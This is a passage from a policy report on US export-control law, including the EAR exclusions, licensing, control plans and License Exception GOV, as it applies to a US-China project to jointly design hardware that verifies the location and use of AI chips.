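Under the committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone has diverted the chips, and Commerce could choose either periodic inspections or signal-based location checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an operator could prepare for "periodic"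 inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on short notice.

Inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that people linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China and then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. They rate signal-based checks as highly effective and argue that exporters could introduce them in about a year using attestation functions that chips already have.

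The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

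The act is not yet law. In July, Senate negotiators planned to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). China condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott's approval as the last the negotiators needed and expected the text of the defence bill within days. Both houses would still have to pass the bill, and the President would have to sign it.

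If the act passes, American companies will gain experience with location checks that an AI agreement could also use. But Chinese officials would first encounter the technology as an American tool for enforcing export controls against China. In a jointly designed version, they would probably want to inspect the firmware, share control of the servers that send the signals, and limit the chips' responses to the location information the agreement requires.

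## Publication and standards work as ways outside export control

Part 734 of the EAR excludes three kinds of information and software from the regulations: published material, the results of research that the researchers intend to publish, and work on public technical standards. When an exclusion applies, an American engineer normally needs no licence from BIS, even if the recipient is on the Entity List. A joint team could therefore do much of its work without applying to BIS, provided it gave up confidentiality for most of the design.

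The wording of the three provisions below is from April 2026. BIS presented its November 2026 rule as a measure on remote access to AI chips, not on publication or standards, but a team should still check the current text before relying on any of them.

### Published information

Under § 734.7, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference that any interested person can attend is enough. The publisher may charge for it. BIS treats a standard as published even if only an organisation's members receive it, provided anyone can join by paying the dues. A project website that only the two laboratories can open does not qualify, no matter how many engineers use it.

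The section sets no limit on how advanced the technology may be and does not require approval before publication. If Nvidia posted the complete layout of the H100 online, the layout would no longer be subject to the EAR. Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to keep it secret, so this route helps Design B more than Design A.

Some unpublished drafts qualify too. According to BIS, an author may send a manuscript, algorithm or dataset to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, if the author intends the content to become public once the recipients accept it. The California engineer can therefore send a draft paper on the signing protocol to a co-author in Shanghai. This does not cover laboratory notes that will never appear in the paper.

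Publication also solves the problem of partners on the Entity List, which restricts only items subject to the EAR. Published information is not subject to the EAR, so an engineer at Huawei may read a public specification for Design B and send comments on it, and an American may reply with other public information. The ban on supporting Chinese military intelligence still applies.

### Huawei's reviewers at the IEEE

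In 2019 the IEEE, an engineering society registered in New York, misjudged how far the Entity List reached. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the list on 16 May. Six days later the IEEE, which publishes many of the world's engineering journals and standards, issued guidance that stopped employees of those companies from editing or reviewing papers.

The China Computer Federation said it would suspend its dealings with the IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. The IEEE asked the US government what the law required, and on 2 June it lifted its restriction on Huawei employees in peer review. It had learned that export controls do not apply to its publication activities, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*. In *A message from the IEEE President*,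 Moura (2019) wrote that the society had acted quickly to protect volunteers from possible penalties. The restriction lasted 11 days and damaged goodwill toward the society in China, although the law had never required it.

The revised guidance, IEEE (2019), is a useful model for a joint project. It allows employees of listed companies to attend and speak at open conferences, submit and review papers, and join technical email lists that are open or have a public archive. It does not cover private conversations, for which the IEEE tells members to consult a lawyer.

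The same distinction would apply at a joint workshop. If a Chinese engineer asks an American in an open session how the enclosure's sensors respond to a fine drill, the answer is public. If she asks over dinner, it is public only if the American says no more than what has already been published. For ordinary tamper sensors, whether the answer is public matters only when her employer is listed.

### Open encryption code

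Firmware that only signs log entries falls under the ordinary rule, so posting it online is enough to take it outside export control. Source code that encrypts data has to meet an extra condition in § 742.15(b) if it uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods. In that case, the team must email the code's web address, or a copy, to BIS and a separate encryption coordinator. It must notify them again if it moves the code to a new address, but not if it updates the code at the same address.

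AES and China's SM4 are both published standards, so a Design B routine that used either would need no notice. The compiled program is also outside the EAR if its source code qualifies. The code still counts as public even if its owner charges royalties on products that use it.

Open publication also helps with code from China, because a private file becomes subject to the EAR once it reaches California. If both laboratories work in a public repository, neither the original nor the corrected version is subject to the EAR. They should post each version before discussing it privately.

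### Fundamental research

Engineers on a research project exchange partial results for months before they have anything to publish. Section 734.8 covers technology and software that arise during "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. The research can be in science, engineering or mathematics, and it doesn't have to take place at a university. Its results must be of a kind that people ordinarily publish and share widely, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

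Suppose a Californian university and the Shanghai laboratory study how fine a drill has to be to get past a sensor mesh, and plan to publish what they find. They can exchange measurements every week and discuss them freely. They could lose the exclusion in several ways:

- *Controlled inputs.* The exclusion covers what comes out of the research, not what someone releases so that it can take place. If a chipmaker lends the team a confidential AI-chip layout, sending it to Shanghai still needs a licence.
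- *A sponsor's veto.* A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent. If the sponsor can block the paper because it dislikes the result, the findings are subject to the EAR.
- *Results kept back.* If the team decides to keep a better mesh design as a trade secret, that design becomes subject to the EAR from then on.
- *Government conditions.* If a US agency funds the work and can refuse permission to publish, or bars foreign researchers, the results don't qualify until the team has satisfied those conditions. A general reminder in the contract that the government may classify information is not such a condition.

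Government review could become more common if the National Security Agency insists on seeing significant code-breaking results first. Under § 734.8, research that a team voluntarily submits for government review counts as intended for publication when the team releases it in line with that review. The weekly exchange with Shanghai might therefore have to stop while the agency reads the results.

Researchers usually keep a flaw confidential until someone has repaired it. Section 734.8 allows short publication delays for patents but does not mention repairs, so BIS might treat a report of the flaw as subject to the EAR until the team publishes it. This would seldom matter with an unlisted partner, but with a listed one the Americans might need a licence to discuss the flaw when fixing it was most urgent.

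### Standards work

Under § 734.10(b), a standard is a document that sets rules or characteristics for products "for common and repeated use". Drafting, revising, interpreting and applying one all count as standards-related activity, as does testing whether a product conforms to it. Technology or software that someone releases for this work is outside the EAR if it meets both of these conditions:

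- *The item is on a short list.* The list covers EAR99 items, items with only anti-terrorism controls, and certain encryption software and technology for cryptographic functions. It also includes a few spacecraft items.
- *The standard is public.* The participants have published it or intend to.

Only the standard itself has to be public, so the engineers can also exchange supporting notes that never appear in it. Neither of the other exclusions would cover those notes. This is most useful for notes on developing Design B's encryption module. Sharing them with China normally requires a licence, but the Americans need none if they release the notes in order to develop a public standard for monitoring devices.

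The list does not include 3E001 technology for AI chips. The table shows how the two conditions combine when the American team sends information to Shanghai.

| Information sent | Item on the list? | Public standard? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on Design B's encryption | Yes | Yes | Outside the EAR |
| The same notes, for a specification that the governments will keep confidential | Yes | No | Licence |
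| Explanation of how an AI chip reaches its performance | No | Yes | Licence |
| Notes on a signing circuit, for a confidential specification | Yes | No | Subject to the EAR, but probably no licence unless the recipient is listed |

It is doubtful that the list covers Design A's own encryption. It includes 5E002 technology for three paragraphs of entry 5A002, but not for 5A002.z, the paragraph for encryption hardware that meets the AI-chip thresholds. The list also excludes technology for breaking cryptography, so a team could not use a standards meeting to share controlled attack tools.

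It is less clear how formal the work has to be. The definition doesn't require a recognised standards body, so in principle the two laboratories could write a standard themselves. But BIS says it intends to support "legitimate" standards work, and a document that two laboratories write for a single device is hardly for common and repeated use. A working group at an established body, open to engineers from other countries, would give the team much better evidence that its work qualifies.

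### How the standards exclusion developed

The exclusion also resulted from the Huawei listing. Huawei was a leading contributor to 5G, and American companies feared that discussing a draft standard with its engineers would count as an illegal export. BIS issued a temporary licence for 5G standards work in May 2019, and in June 2020 replaced it with a rule that let companies release some low-level technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates within standards organisations.

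The 2020 rule did not cover other listed organisations. American companies stopped sharing information in meetings that those organisations attended, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. In September 2022, BIS extended the rule to organisations listed under § 744.11, the main provision for listings. By then it had listed more than 400 others under different provisions. One organisation warned that its lawyers would keep it out of any meeting that listed parties might attend.

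The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) replaced exceptions for particular recipients with a rule that places the information itself outside the EAR, so a company no longer has to check every participant against the restricted-party lists. BIS reasoned that losing American leadership in standards would harm national security far more than the "limited release" of low-level technology. This probably also explains why AI-chip technology is not on the rule's list of covered technology, and a verification team shouldn't expect BIS to read that list generously.

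The 2024 rule also made clear that work on a standard still counts after the standard is published. One commenter had described "plugfests", at which competing companies privately test whether their unreleased products work together. BIS agreed with most of the comments on this subject but didn't mention plugfests. If a verifier built in California couldn't read the logs of a Design B unit built in Shanghai to the same public standard, the two teams could probably exchange confidential details to find out why, as long as those details were on the list.

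### Applying the exclusions to the six exchanges

| Exchange | Best route outside the EAR | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Publish it, or draft it as a public standard | Unpublished details of how an AI chip achieves its performance |
| Cryptographic code | Post the source code, with notice to BIS if the cryptography is non-standard | Code in a private repository, unless it qualifies as standards work |
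| Circuit design files | Publish the files for Design B or for the signing block alone | The AI chip's layout, which its owner is unlikely to publish |
| Prototype hardware | None | All of it |
| Engineers working together | Open meetings, fundamental research or standards work | Answers that draw on an employer's confidential technology |
| Reports of flaws found in testing | Publish after the repair, or share as results of fundamental research | Reports the team keeps confidential, and unpublished attack tools |

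The three exclusions cover only information and software, so the twenty Design B units remain subject to the EAR even if all their drawings are online. A listed laboratory could not receive the units without a licence. It might build its own from the public files, but any American chips it used would also be subject to the EAR.

Commercial confidentiality also limits which circuit design files a team can publish. A chip's owner can usually publish its logical design, which describes what the circuits do. But the layout also contains details of the factory's manufacturing process, which most factories give customers only under a confidentiality agreement. In 2020 Google and SkyWater, an American chipmaker, published the process details for a 130-nanometre line, so a team can make a simple chip with a fully public layout. A signing processor could be made on a process this old, but a chip that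 has to read a fast network link probably could not.

### RISC-V and proposals to restrict open projects

Many American and Chinese companies already work together on RISC-V, a free instruction set (the specification of the commands through which software controls a processor). OpenTitan and Caliptra, the open security projects that Aarne and Petrie suggest as starting points for a joint device, both use RISC-V processors. RISC-V International, which manages the specification, moved from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020, partly to protect itself from the politics of the chip industry, according to CSET.

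Some members of Congress want to restrict American participation in RISC-V. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023), members of both parties argued that China uses RISC-V to escape export controls and learn from American engineers. They wrote that the Commerce Department could already use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence from any US person who works with China on the technology. RISC-V International answered that it provides no chip designs and compared its specification to Ethernet and USB (HotHardware's *RISC-V Issues Open Standards Warning As US Lawmakers Mull Restrictions*).

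Senator Mark Warner made a narrower proposal in September 2025, asking BIS to consider applying its deemed-export authority to American contributions to projects that Chinese companies on the Entity List help govern. Warner (2025) states that Chinese companies held nearly half the seats on RISC-V's board, and that two of them, Huawei and Phytium, were on the Entity List. He also named the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which writes a standard for the network links between AI servers. Design B would have to monitor such links, so its designers might need to work with that consortium or others like it.

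The deemed-export rule would not do what Warner wants, because it applies only to technology subject to the EAR. In a statement carried by Dawn, Warner said he fears that export-control laws "are not equipped" to deal with open-source technology. BIS would have to narrow the exclusions or create a new control on US persons, which can apply to work outside the EAR. Part 734 contained no such change in April 2026.

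CSET argues that restrictions on RISC-V would probably backfire. BIS can't stop a Swiss organisation from publishing a standard or admitting Chinese members, so it could only force Americans out. Chinese companies would keep working on the standard, with more influence over it, and American start-ups might move abroad. AI chips mostly use their makers' own instruction sets, so restricting RISC-V would do little to strengthen the existing controls on them.

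Unlike RISC-V, a verification standard for a jointly trusted device could not survive without American engineers. A cautious project might keep listed companies off its governing board, since Warner's proposal concerns organisations in which they hold such roles. The Chinese government would probably resist, because the device would monitor chips that some of those companies make.

### Whether openness would help attackers

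All of these routes depend on publishing a great deal, and a published design shows attackers where to physically tamper with the hardware. Ordinary makers of secure hardware often keep some details confidential for this reason.

In a joint project, however, the most capable attacker is likely to be one of the two governments. Its engineers would have helped design the device, so it would already have the drawings, and its data centres would hold thousands of units it could take apart. Keeping the drawings confidential would hide them only from other states and criminals, who have less to gain from forging a data centre's logs.

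Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes early. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. HAWK's designers had published their signature scheme, so an AI-found attack on it came before any product depended on the scheme. One commenter on the standards rules warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that large listed companies might not report the flaws they find if they are excluded from standards work. The commenter gave no example, but the Shanghai laboratory would have little reason to report flaws in a design it could not help correct.

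These replies are convincing for the signing protocol and the code but weaker for the enclosure, because a published way through the sensor mesh could work on every unit until someone replaced the mesh. The designers could reduce this risk by publishing the general design but giving each unit a different, randomly chosen mesh pattern and keeping that pattern secret, like a key. Anything else they keep confidential becomes subject to the EAR again, and sharing it with a listed partner would need a licence.

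### Chinese restrictions on public work

An American exclusion from export control has no effect in China. The California engineer could post her signing protocol today, but the Shanghai engineer would have to check several Chinese rules before posting an improvement to it.

She can discuss what others have published, but the exemptions in China's dual-use list may not cover releasing her own unpublished engineering know-how. Officials could also treat her post as an export of restricted chip-design technology if foreigners can read it. If her improvement repairs a flaw, she has to keep the flaw confidential until users can get the fix. If she works for a state institute, its secrecy office may also have to approve the post.

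The Americans could therefore publish first and let the Chinese team comment on public material while it seeks approval for its own contributions. Chinese officials have 45 working days to decide whether to license restricted technology, so a Chinese contribution could arrive four revisions late if the working group revised its draft every two weeks.

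## Licences and divided development under existing law

Even with publication and standards work, parts of the project remain under US export control, including the AI chip's layout, confidential notes on encryption, and any hardware for a listed laboratory. The American team needs a licence from BIS to share these. The two sides could also divide the work so that they have much less to share.

### Applying for a licence

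Suppose the California laboratory wants to send its Shanghai partner the development notes for Design B's encryption module. It applies for a licence through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s online system, naming the parties, the classification (5E002), the value and the intended use. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that the form takes about half an hour to complete.

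The letter that goes with a technology application takes much longer to write. The laboratory has to explain where and how the Shanghai engineers will use the notes, in what form it will send them, and whether comparable technology is available abroad. It also has to define the "technical scope", the limits of what the licence would let it share.

If the laboratory applies to send version 3 of a document, it will need another licence for version 4. A single licence can cover every draft if the application is to share the technology for one encryption module, with a stated algorithm and top speed, though this broader scope gives officials more to object to. BIS licences generally last four years.

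BIS reviews applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The time limits for each stage add up to 90 calendar days:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 days |
| The departments recommend approval or refusal | 30 days |
| If they disagree, the chair of an interdepartmental Operating Committee decides | 14 days |
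| A department that objects appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| A department that still objects appeals to a cabinet-level board | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| The last appeal goes to the President | 5 days to appeal |

The licence review clock stops only in a few situations, such as while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it gives its reasons and allows the applicant 20 days to reply.

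### How long licences take in practice

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and processed nearly 20 per cent fewer applications. These official figures appear in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026), a survey report for the US-China Business Council, a trade group. They cover exports to all countries, and the average excludes pending applications.

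Chip companies report much longer waits. CSIS surveyed American technology exporters between January and March 2026, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. More than half said their reviews took over 180 days on average, and only 22 per cent reported averages within the legal limit. Among the 20 companies that named China as a main market, the median was 210 days, compared with 135 days for seven others. CSIS could not separate these companies' applications for China from their applications for other countries.

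In the council's July 2026 survey, two-thirds of companies had licence applications pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had some pending for one to two years. About a third complained of delays to deemed-export licences, which the visitor from Shanghai would need in order to read the encryption notes in California.

Each survey had only 31 respondents, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are rough. Several companies also told CSIS that applications for China seemed to wait at the final stage for policy guidance from BIS's leaders, a delay that a better application would not shorten.

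If a licence took 210 days, a joint team that revised its design every two weeks would get through 15 revisions before it arrived. The team might also struggle to get the rulings that many of its classifications depend on. Zheng reports that 57 per cent of companies in the council's survey complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers and 48 per cent of unclear interpretations of policy. The agency may soon have fewer resources, as Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes proposed cuts to its budget that faced growing opposition from both parties in December 2026.

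### Which applications are likely to succeed

The table shows the review policy for exports to an unlisted civilian laboratory in Shanghai.

| Item | Review policy |
|---|---|
| Notes on Design B's encryption (5E002) | General policy of approval for civil users and uses |
| Finished H200 sent directly from the United States | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| Finished H200 sent from a third country | Presumption of denial |
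| Layout of an H100-class or H200-class chip (3E001) | Presumption of denial |
| Software that extracts a chip's layout (3D907) | Presumption of denial |

The encryption notes have the best prospects. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, officials reviewing national security items for China consider whether the recipient can store the item securely, whether US officials can check how it is used, and whether the Chinese government has policies for diverting civilian imports to military use. American officials can inspect a Chinese laboratory only if China's Commerce Ministry cooperates, but a project that both governments supported could arrange the visits in advance. If the device were also meant for military data centres, the laboratory could no longer describe the use as purely civil.

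The policy for AI-chip technology contains no exception for verification. BIS can approve an application despite a presumption of denial, but the team would have to persuade several departments that its project deserved special treatment. The team would do better to ask first for a ruling that the file describes only the signing block and isn't 3E001 technology.

### The January 2026 rule for finished chips

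On 15 January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some finished AI chips. The exporter has to show that it meets these conditions:

- *Performance.* The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, qualifies.
- *Supply.* The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
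- *Volume.* The combined TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau is at most half that of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States.
- *Users.* No military or listed organisation will use the chips, even remotely. The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries.
- *Testing.* An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample from each shipment there before export.

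The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made abroad has to enter the country first, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the White House announced a 25 per cent tariff on chips in this performance range the day before the rule took effect. An H200 made in Taiwan can therefore incur the tariff when it enters the United States for laboratory testing before going on to China.

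The rule covers only "commodities", which the EAR define as goods, excluding technology and software. Nvidia could therefore get a licence to sell the Shanghai laboratory an H200 and still face a presumption of denial if it applied to share the chip's layout. The November rule rewrote some of the licence requirements that this policy refers to, so an applicant should check the current wording.

The rule could help with Design B, because the Shanghai laboratory could test the device on a licensed H200 server. Transferring the server to a partner in Beijing would require another licence, and the application would face a presumption of denial. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) confirms that the easier policy does not cover transfers within China.

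A new chip containing Design A would not qualify. It wasn't on sale in January 2026, and its volume cap would be zero, because the cap is half the volume sold to American customers and none of them has bought one. An H200 with only its firmware changed might qualify, since exporters may explain changes to a model's specifications, but BIS would have to decide whether it was still the same product.

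### Whether the rule could be a model for technology

BIS could write a similar policy for verification technology. It would replace the performance limit with a technical scope and the volume cap with a list of named engineers, and it would require an independent reviewer to check each file before it left the country. This would need no new statute, and BIS issued the January rule without asking for public comment beforehand. Applicants could also cite BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who defended the rule by arguing that "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology" (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

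The testing condition would need the most change. The laboratory must be free of Chinese control, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time for any reason. The laboratory can assure Washington that a chip is within the limits, but Chinese officials would have little reason to trust it. A joint project would need a reviewer that both governments accept, or one from each side.

Testing also stops when the chips leave the United States. After that, BIS relies largely on the buyer's screening and on what the buyer tells the exporter. Morgan Lewis warns that recent enforcement cases show a buyer's assurances don't excuse an exporter who ignores other warning signs. Controls on technology would have the same weakness, because nobody can easily tell whether an engineer has reused what she read.

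### Licence conditions and penalties

BIS typically limits a technology licence to named recipients and a stated use, and forbids those recipients to pass the technology on. It may also require reports and a security plan. Exporters must keep their records for five years. Breaking a condition is an export violation even if the licence remains valid.

A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. In 2025 the maximum was about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS can also bar the offender from exporting, which could end an American chip company's foreign business. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of design tools to a front for a Chinese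 military university on the Entity List.

A verification team should ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an unusual condition in its encryption licence, one that also covers later software that only corrects defects. Under BIS's review policies, licences for missile-related items normally include this coverage. With a similar term, the Californians could send a repair as soon as they had written it, instead of leaving a known flaw open while they applied for another licence.

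### How a technology control plan works

A technology control plan sets out how an organisation will keep controlled information from people not authorised to receive it. BIS can make one a condition of a licence. A plan does not replace a licence, but it can keep the work to activities that don't need one.

For Design A, the Californian company could divide its staff into two teams. A chip team would work with the full layout of the AI chip, and a joint team, including the Chinese engineers, would see only the signing block and a description of its connections. The two teams would use separate rooms and file systems. Suppose a Chinese engineer asks how often a counter on the AI chip updates:

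1. She sends the question in writing to a gatekeeper, an American engineer who may see both designs.
2. The gatekeeper drafts an answer that leaves out how the chip reaches its performance.
3. An export-control specialist classifies the answer and marks the file with its classification, the licence or exclusion that covers it, and the people who may read it.
4. The file system gives access only to those people and records who opens the file and when.
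5. An outside monitor reviews the access records, attends some meetings and can stop a release.

The US government already requires such arrangements for some satellites. When an American satellite is launched in a country that is neither a NATO member nor a major non-NATO ally, BIS requires a control plan approved by the Defense Department, a separate encryption plan approved by the National Security Agency, and Defense Department monitoring of all launch activities. BIS's current policy is to refuse satellite exports to China, so these rules are a precedent for the method but not for approving a Chinese partner.

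In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed. A Loral executive led a group that reviewed the Chinese investigation, and the group's draft report reached the Chinese side before US officials had cleared it. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend $6 million on compliance, without admitting wrongdoing. A verification project's plan should settle in advance who may send a flaw report and who must clear it, because engineers are most eager to help each other after a failure.

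Control plans also obstruct the purpose of joint design. The Chinese engineers want to know why each part of the device is there, but the gatekeeper must withhold some of that information. The withheld information could conceal a deliberate weakness. The Chinese team would need its own gatekeeper for restricted technology, so some exchanges would have to pass two reviews. Control plans suit Design B better because little of that device needs protecting.

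### Building separately to one specification

The partners could avoid most of these reviews by developing their devices separately. They would agree on an open specification for Design B, and then each would build its own version at home. An American team working in California with no foreign members exports nothing, so it needs no export licence for its development work. The same is largely true of a Chinese team that keeps its work in Shanghai.

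The two teams would still exchange test cases. One might contain 10,000 made-up log entries, a challenge number and the digest that a correct device should produce. Both devices would process the entries, and their digests would have to match it exactly. Another might leave out entry 4,217 to see whether both devices report the gap. Signatures need a different check because many signature schemes add a random number, so the result differs each time. Each team would use its own software to check that the other's signatures were valid.

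| Exchange | What divided development leaves |
|---|---|
| Written specification | A published document |
| Cryptographic code | Nothing; each side writes its own |
| Circuit design files | Nothing, unless one side later inspects the other's device |
| Prototype hardware | Nothing during development; finished units may still cross the border |
| Engineers working together | Open meetings about the specification |
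| Reports of flaws found in testing | Test results and warnings about errors in the specification |

Published test cases are not subject to the EAR, and a result such as "failed case 212" reveals almost nothing about a circuit. Results from made-up workloads should also cause few problems under Chinese data law.

If the laboratories build separate devices, the Californian laboratory no longer counts as a supplier of the Shanghai version, so China's disclosure rules probably bar the Shanghai laboratory from warning it about a flaw in that version until the flaw is public. The Shanghai laboratory could still give a warning if the error was in the specification and therefore also affected the Californian device.

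### What separate development cannot prove

Test cases show only how a device behaves on those cases. A dishonest maker could program it to falsify its log after receiving one particular 128-bit challenge, and a trillion random tests would have only about a one in 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> chance of including that challenge. Such tests also can't show whether the maker kept copies of the private keys or whether the enclosure would stop a drill.

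The partners could rely less on any one maker by attaching an American unit and a Chinese unit to the same network link. A tap can feed both, so a falsified log from one unit would not match the other unit's log. But to find out which unit was wrong, inspectors would need design files or samples to take apart.

Two units can also share a mistake. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written to one specification. In 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed together, far more often than independent errors would explain. Separate American and Chinese teams would protect better against sabotage than against errors caused by a difficult passage in the specification that both misunderstood.

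The Chinese operator would also worry that the American unit was leaking secrets. The operator could pass everything the unit sends through a Chinese device that allows only messages in the agreed format, but the random part of a signature can carry hidden data. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, identified this problem in the late 1970s while studying how to monitor American and Soviet missile silos. A signature in the smallest version of NIST's main post-quantum scheme is about 2,400 bytes. If the unit sent one a day, it could never leak a large AI model, but it could leak an encryption key.

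Installing both sides' units at every site requires shipping finished hardware across the border, and the supercomputer rule could require a licence for units going to a large AI cluster. Neither side would have to ship anything if each monitored its own data centres with its own device, but then the verifier would depend on equipment made by the country it was checking.

### Moving the work to a third country

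Working in a neutral country, such as Singapore, can make meetings easier, but it doesn't remove the need for licences. American technology stays subject to the EAR when it leaves the United States, and American engineers remain US persons wherever they live. An export that only passes through Singapore on its way to Shanghai counts as an export to China.

Since November 2026, sending AI chips and their technology to Singapore has also required a licence, unless the recipient qualifies as an American-headquartered company. A joint laboratory with a Chinese parent would be worse off than an independent one. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a Singapore customer with a Chinese parent, which would face a presumption of denial even for a chip that BIS might license directly to China. An H200 sent to Shanghai through Singapore would also not get the case-by-case review available for a direct export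 from the United States.

China's export controls would still apply to what the Chinese engineers brought to Singapore or explained there. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act also controls some transfers of goods and technology. Encryption hardware sent from Singapore to Shanghai could therefore need a Singaporean permit as well as US authorisation.

The host government also takes a risk. In the November rule, BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. Singapore was still studying the rule's details on 17 November (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Its government would probably want written assurance from Washington before hosting a laboratory with Chinese partners.

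The November limit on computing power for Chinese companies would also apply to a trusted data centre that re-runs declared work. Using foreign-made servers with only a few American chips would not avoid the limit because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the new control applies however little American content the servers contain.

A third country is more useful as neutral ground than as a place with looser export rules. It could store sealed reference units of Design B, or host tests in which both teams watched an independent laboratory cut devices open. The partners would still have to classify every unit and every file before it arrived, and check again before anyone took the results home.

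## Agreements between governments and their precedents

Licences and divided development keep the project within rules meant for ordinary exports. The American and Chinese governments could instead sign an agreement on verification and exempt the work it requires. The EAR already exempt some supplies for nuclear and chemical-weapons inspectors. The two countries have cooperated under supervision before, on satellite launches and nuclear security, but both efforts broke down.

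### License Exception GOV

License Exception GOV lets exporters supply certain official bodies without applying for a licence. The June 2026 version of eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* has four parts that matter here:

| Part | Who it serves | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, its European counterpart | Goods and software for nuclear safeguards | No technology and no controlled encryption |
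| (b) | US agencies and exporters working for them | Goods, software and technology, including for programmes with other governments | The programme must have a legal basis |
| (c) | Cooperating governments and NATO | Items for official use | China is not a cooperating government |
| (d) | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Inspection equipment and some related technology | No samples that inspectors collect in the United States |

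Under part (a), an exporter ships equipment to the IAEA's offices in Vienna, Toronto or Tokyo. The agency may then take the equipment to any country, but must keep control of it and bring it back when the agency no longer needs it. On the same terms, inspectors could carry a Design B unit to Shanghai and use it there, but couldn't leave it with Chinese engineers to cut open.

Part (d) also allows foreign inspectors to look at controlled American equipment during a chemical-weapons inspection, and Americans to explain it to them, as long as everyone strictly protects confidential business information. It covers technology related to the inspected sites, the training of inspectors, and the operation and repair of their instruments, but not the joint design of a new instrument.

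BIS couldn't extend either part to AI chips just by adding a new inspectorate's name. The December 2025 text of BIS's *License Exceptions* allows only part (b) of GOV to be used for AI-chip items and their technology going to China or to organisations headquartered there.

Part (b) is therefore the most useful to a joint project, and it has no general exclusion for China or for encryption. It lets US agencies export what they need for a programme with a foreign government that is "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". Support contractors may do the same if they work in a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision. A private company can also take part if it meets three main conditions:

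- The agreement is in force, or the arrangement is already operating.
- The head of the responsible US agency, or a delegate, authorises the company in writing and lists the items, the recipients and any limits on releasing technology.
- The company has a contract with a US agency to provide the items.

If the Energy Department ran a verification programme with the Chinese government and hired the California laboratory, the laboratory could send the encryption notes for Design B to named engineers in Shanghai without a BIS licence. Read literally, part (b) would even cover an AI chip's layout. If the Defense Department were the customer, the contract would also have to name civil uses to keep the device outside the ITAR.

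Part (b) doesn't override other laws, and a partner on the Entity List would normally still need a licence. BIS can also suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice. The 2026 talks have produced no joint work on hardware, so there is no programme for part (b) to support.

### What an exception for AI verification would contain

Part (b) requires a US agency to run the programme and to hire each private exporter. An exception written for AI verification could also cover universities, companies with no government contract and a future international inspectorate. In plain words, it might say:

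1. *When it applies.* The exception applies while the United States and China have a written agreement on AI verification in force.
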